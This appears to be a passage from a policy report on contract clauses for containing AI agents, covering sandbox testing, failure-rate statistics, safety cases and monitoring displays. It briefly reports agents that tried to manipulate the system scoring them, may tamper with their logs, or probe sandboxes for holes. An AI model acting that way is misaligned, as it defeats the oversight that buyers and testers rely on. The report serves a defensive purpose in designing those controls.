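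The rules with the heaviest fines leave the barrier largely undefined. The cyber agencies describe barriers in more detail, but companies face no direct fine for ignoring their advice. A contract can combine a precise description with a penalty, so it is a good place to try out a containment rule.

The rules also protect different people. The FedRAMP and GSA rules mainly protect the customer and its data, but Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in. The state laws cover harm to outsiders only when it is catastrophic. A city that writes its own clause should therefore list other people's computers among the things its agent must not reach, even though other people would suffer most of the damage.

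OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both California's SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk. This saves paperwork and lets officials in both places hold OpenAI to the same text. But the framework's risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally, so both regulators could miss the same test inside the company.

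### Four forms of requirement

Anyone writing a containment rule must decide how much of the barrier to specify. The table shows four ways to write such a rule for the permits office.

| Form | Example | Checking | Cost | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: names the safeguard | "Run the agent in a virtual machine" | An inspector looks at the settings | Low for the buyer, high for a seller with another design | Poor, because a better safeguard may not comply |
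| Performance: names the result | "No resident's record may leave the office" | A skilled tester tries to make the barrier fail | Repeated tests, but the seller can choose the cheapest barrier that passes | The wording lasts longer than any test result |
| Tiered: depends on the agent's capability and access | "An agent that can change a public website needs an outside test" | Easy for access, hard for capability | Low for simple agents, high for dangerous ones | Good, if someone keeps the thresholds up to date |
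| Safety case: asks for an argument | "Show why this agent is acceptably safe for this work" | Experts look for gaps in the argument | High for both sides | Good, if the seller withdraws the case when an assumption fails |

**Prescriptive rules** suit an office with no security specialists, because almost anyone can check whether they are met. They work best for safeguards that engineers have trusted for years, such as refusing connections that aren't on an approved list. Rules about newer methods can become obsolete quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI admitted its safety rulebook was outdated and began to rewrite all of it. A legislature usually can't replace its rules within weeks, as a company can.

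**Performance requirements** let the company choose the method. In November, OpenAI said it had a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A rule with that limit would be easy to check with a stopwatch, and the company could switch to a better mechanism whenever it found one.

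The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order to stop, but in OpenAI's September incident staff took hours to stop the run after the first alert. A buyer should therefore measure the time from the alert. Even 35 seconds may be too long for some agents, since one that sends ten records a second could send 350 in that time. The stop must also work when other parts of the system have failed. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot whose stop command waits in the same blocked queue as its other commands.

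**Tiered requirements** have support from OpenAI, whose head of global affairs calls for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A stronger model needs a stronger barrier, but access matters just as much as capability. A mediocre model with the password to a city's website could do more damage than a more capable one that can only read public documents.

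Sorting agents by access first would be practical, because the buyer can list what each one can reach. An agent would then move up a tier if tests showed that its model could carry out cyberattacks without help. Sellers might try to avoid the top tier by splitting one agent into two, each with less access, so the tier should depend on the combined access of all agents that can pass work to one another.

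*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a **safety case** as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

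OpenAI's guidelines are a useful model for presenting and challenging the evidence. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem could invalidate the case, staff must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report.

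A small buyer could easily require a similar dissent. The permits office, for example, could ask for two pages on how the agent might get out, written by an engineer who did not work on the product. The veto is a less useful model, because everyone who holds it at OpenAI works for a company that loses time and money when a run stops.

A good safety case also lists its assumptions, which helps people notice when it is out of date. Suppose one assumption in the seller's case is that the agent can reach the internet only through one monitored gateway. If the office later adds a tool with its own connection, anyone can point to the assumption that is no longer true, which they couldn't do if the seller had provided only a certificate marked "secure".

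But the permits office probably couldn't judge a full safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also limits its proposal to companies that develop the underlying models, leaving out those that build products on them. Safety cases seem better suited to laboratories, where a test may be unlike any before it and a regulator could employ people to challenge the argument. For ordinary business agents, a performance requirement with a few prescriptive rules is probably best, and tiers can determine which agents need the full test.

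### How much does a clean test prove?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that models' cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026, so a barrier's passing a test against one model is weak evidence that it will hold against the next.

Even for the same model, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a tester runs the office's agent *n* times and it never crosses the boundary. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

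(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the agent does 50,000 runs a month, that rate would mean 50 failures a month. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 runs aren't enough to show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a month, the tester would need 150,000 clean runs. At a minute each, they would take 104 days on one machine, or about a day on 100 machines.

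A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 79 failures a month. A contract should require the seller to report every run, because the seller could otherwise dismiss one failure as a fluke and submit only the other 2,999.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. The tester may have written 30 scenarios and repeated each one 100 times. Repeats of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than new scenarios would. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as only about 59 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 5%, or 2,500 failures a month. If no run fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results, so they have to assume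 a value and should state it.

Agents may also affect one another's results. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the July incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. If agents can share what they learn, one could escape after thousands of clean runs, and many others could then copy it. A tester who wants independent runs must wipe everything between runs. If the agents will work as a group in practice, the tester should also test them as a group.

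The formula also treats each run as a random draw, but in real use an attacker who plants instructions looks for the input most likely to work. A capable agent may search for weaknesses too. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July incident and told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She expects agents to be much more capable within six months and to look for holes if their motives stay the same. She still wants uniformly enforced minimum standards, but they would also have to ensure that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

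These statistical limits apply mainly to what an agent chooses to do. If a firewall blocks every address not on a list, the agent's choices matter much less. An assessor can read the list and try a few dozen forbidden connections, without needing 150,000 runs. The firewall could still have an undiscovered flaw, but ordinary mistakes in it are easy to find. Buyers should therefore put as many restrictions as possible outside the model, and use large samples to study what the agent does within them.

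### Measuring the sandbox

A buyer who receives several kinds of evidence needs a way to combine them. Singh and colleagues grade evidence about a sandbox on 15 dimensions, including containment, the quality of its records, and how well it represents attacks. Each grade is strong, moderate, weak, absent or unclear. Under their weakest-link rule, a claim gets the lowest of the grades it depends on, and "unclear" counts as "absent".

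The rule applies to an agent that does well on practice websites and simulated tools. Its test records may be excellent, but if nobody has shown that its permission limits hold on real accounts, the evidence of containment is graded "absent", and so is the claim that the agent is safe to use on real accounts. More practice runs would not change that grade, so the seller knows to test the permission limits on real accounts next.

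The grades are judgements and don't give a probability of failure. A seller could also improve its result by deciding that an awkward dimension is irrelevant. The paper forbids this, but a buyer would need someone who could spot it. A city could make this easier by listing the relevant dimensions in its tender. For the permits office's coding agent, these might be containment, monitoring, attack tests and the ability to repeat a test with the same versions.

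For agents that use tools, the paper suggests collecting a list of permissions, full transcripts, and snapshots of the system's state. It also suggests "canary" tests, in which testers plant fake secrets and check whether they leak, and a graph of how much less useful the agent becomes as its security tightens. The graph would be particularly helpful to a buyer. If the permits office saw that blocking uploads stops the agent from completing 2% of its tasks, it would have little reason to allow uploads.

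Testers should also keep the logs and the scoring system out of the agent's reach, because an agent that alters its own logs can make a weak barrier look strong. Cotra found that the agents in the July incident were trying to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

Most of these measurements describe the sandbox on the day of the test. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and found that many show users that an agent is running in a sandbox, but not the sandbox's current condition. They suggest displaying its age and any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out. Because developers have little commercial reason to show this, the paper recommends that regulators make it a priority.

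The paper leaves open which measures to use and how to test a sandbox's strength without risking a real escape. It also warns that a poor measure could lead users to think a broken sandbox is working. For example, a count of blocked connections may be zero because the agent attempted no forbidden connections or because the monitor has stopped working. The permits office could distinguish the two by having the system make one harmless forbidden request from inside the sandbox every day. If the request doesn't appear in the log, the monitor needs repair.

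A useful display for the office might show:

- the model version now running and the version the tester examined;
- the date of the last attempt to cross the barrier;
- any changes to permissions or approved addresses since then;
- whether the monitor caught today's forbidden request;
- how long the last shutdown drill took.

If the two model versions did not match, the office would know that its test result was out of date, but none of these measures proves that the sandbox is secure.

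### One clause in three drafts

Suppose the permits office wants to put a containment requirement into its contract for the coding agent. Its first draft reads:

> The seller shall provide adequate sandboxing for the agent.

Any seller could sign this. If the agent later leaked data, each side could hire an expert to defend its own reading of "adequate". The wording will never look outdated, but only because it requires so little. It still has some value because it establishes that the seller is responsible for a sandbox.

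The second draft names a technology:

> The seller shall run the agent in a virtual machine.

Someone from the office could check this in an afternoon. But the seller could comply while giving the agent every password in the office and an unrestricted internet connection. If a better kind of barrier appeared next year, a seller that adopted it would be in breach.

The third draft is longer:

> 1. **Boundary.** The agent may read the forms repository and write to a draft copy, which staff review before it goes live. It may not reach residents' records, any password or key that still works after its current task ends, or any outside computer not on the attached list. It may download from listed computers but may send files or code only to the server that runs its model.
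> 2. **Test.** Before the agent starts work, an independent tester with the agent's permissions shall spend five days trying to cross the boundary. The tester shall use a separate copy of the system, filled with invented records. The system passes if no invented record leaves it, it logs every forbidden attempt, and it automatically stops the agent within 60 seconds of any attempt to reach the records.
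> 3. **Evidence.** The seller shall give the office the full test report, including failed runs, the versions of the model and sandbox, and a list of the agent's permissions. The seller shall keep the agent's logs for a year where the agent can't alter them.
> 4. **Incident notice.** The seller shall notify the office within 24 hours of learning that the agent has crossed the boundary, even if it caused no harm.
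> 5. **Retest.** A test result covers only the model, tools and permissions that the tester examined. The seller shall not put a new model, tool or permission into use until the system passes again.
> 6. **Expiry.** Every result expires after six months. Without a current result, the agent may read the repository but may not write to it or connect to any outside computer except its model's server.

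This draft doesn't specify a virtual machine, so the seller can use any barrier that passes the test. It still specifies the boundary, because the office knows better than the seller which of the office's systems an agent should never touch. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the boundary must make an exception for the model's server, because the agent has to send that server the code it is working on. The office should also ask what the developer does with that code.

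The retest triggers resemble a commitment OpenAI has made under EU rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The permits office's rule is cruder, because any new model, tool or permission triggers a retest. That will sometimes mean testing a harmless change, but the seller can't avoid a test by deciding that the risk has stayed the same.

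The seller can comply only if it knows when the model changes. If another company hosts the model, the seller needs a fixed version or a promise of advance notice. Developers of open-weight models may not know who uses their models, and PSC, the contractors' association, told GSA that the obligations GSA's draft clause would pass on to these developers were unworkable. But a downloaded model doesn't change by itself, so the seller can record which version it installed and test again when it installs a different one.

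Frequent tests are practical only if they are short. An AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. If the model changed every three months and each change required an eight-week assessment, the agent would be under assessment for more than half the year. Five days is a reasonable compromise, although a tester will find less in that time.

The cost could still be too much for a small office. If a tester charges $1,500 a day, a five-day test costs $7,500, and four a year cost $30,000. But if 50 cities buy the same product, the seller can test the shared parts once and divide the cost among them. Each city would then need only a shorter test of its own permissions and connections. An office that couldn't afford even that could give the agent less access, which would often be better anyway.

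The office should also add enforcement terms. GSA's March draft took precedence over other contract terms on AI, including the seller's commercial licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The permits office needs a similar provision, or the seller's standard terms might override the clause. GSA's June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That process is fair when a report is late, but the office must be able to suspend an agent immediately if its barrier has failed.

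### What the third draft still misses

The agent could do harm without crossing the boundary. It might write insecure code into the draft copy, and a tired employee might approve it. Like the agent that leaked the customer table with valid credentials, it would have used only the access it was given. The office could require automated security checks and a second reviewer for sensitive changes, but those measures control the quality of the agent's work and aren't part of containment.

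The boundary also allows some traffic that could carry data out. A download request contains a little information, and the model's server receives a lot. The tester can look for misuse of these routes, but five days of attempts can't rule it out. A future model might also find a flaw that neither the tester nor the current model could, so the result has to expire. The six-month period has no scientific basis, and the office should choose a shorter one if its agent gains more access.

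A contract with the seller doesn't stop the office's own staff from making mistakes. An employee could paste a permanent password into the repository or connect the agent to a new system without telling anyone. The office needs an internal rule that matches the clause, and someone with the authority to refuse requests for more access.

Outsiders get only indirect protection, because a company whose computers the agent attacked usually couldn't sue under the office's contract.

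The expiry date will be hardest to enforce when the office depends on the agent. If a test result expired the day before the permit application deadline, and the online form had just broken, the manager would be tempted to extend the expiry date by a week. The office should decide in advance who can grant an extension and for how long, and make sure that at least one employee can still repair the form without the agent.
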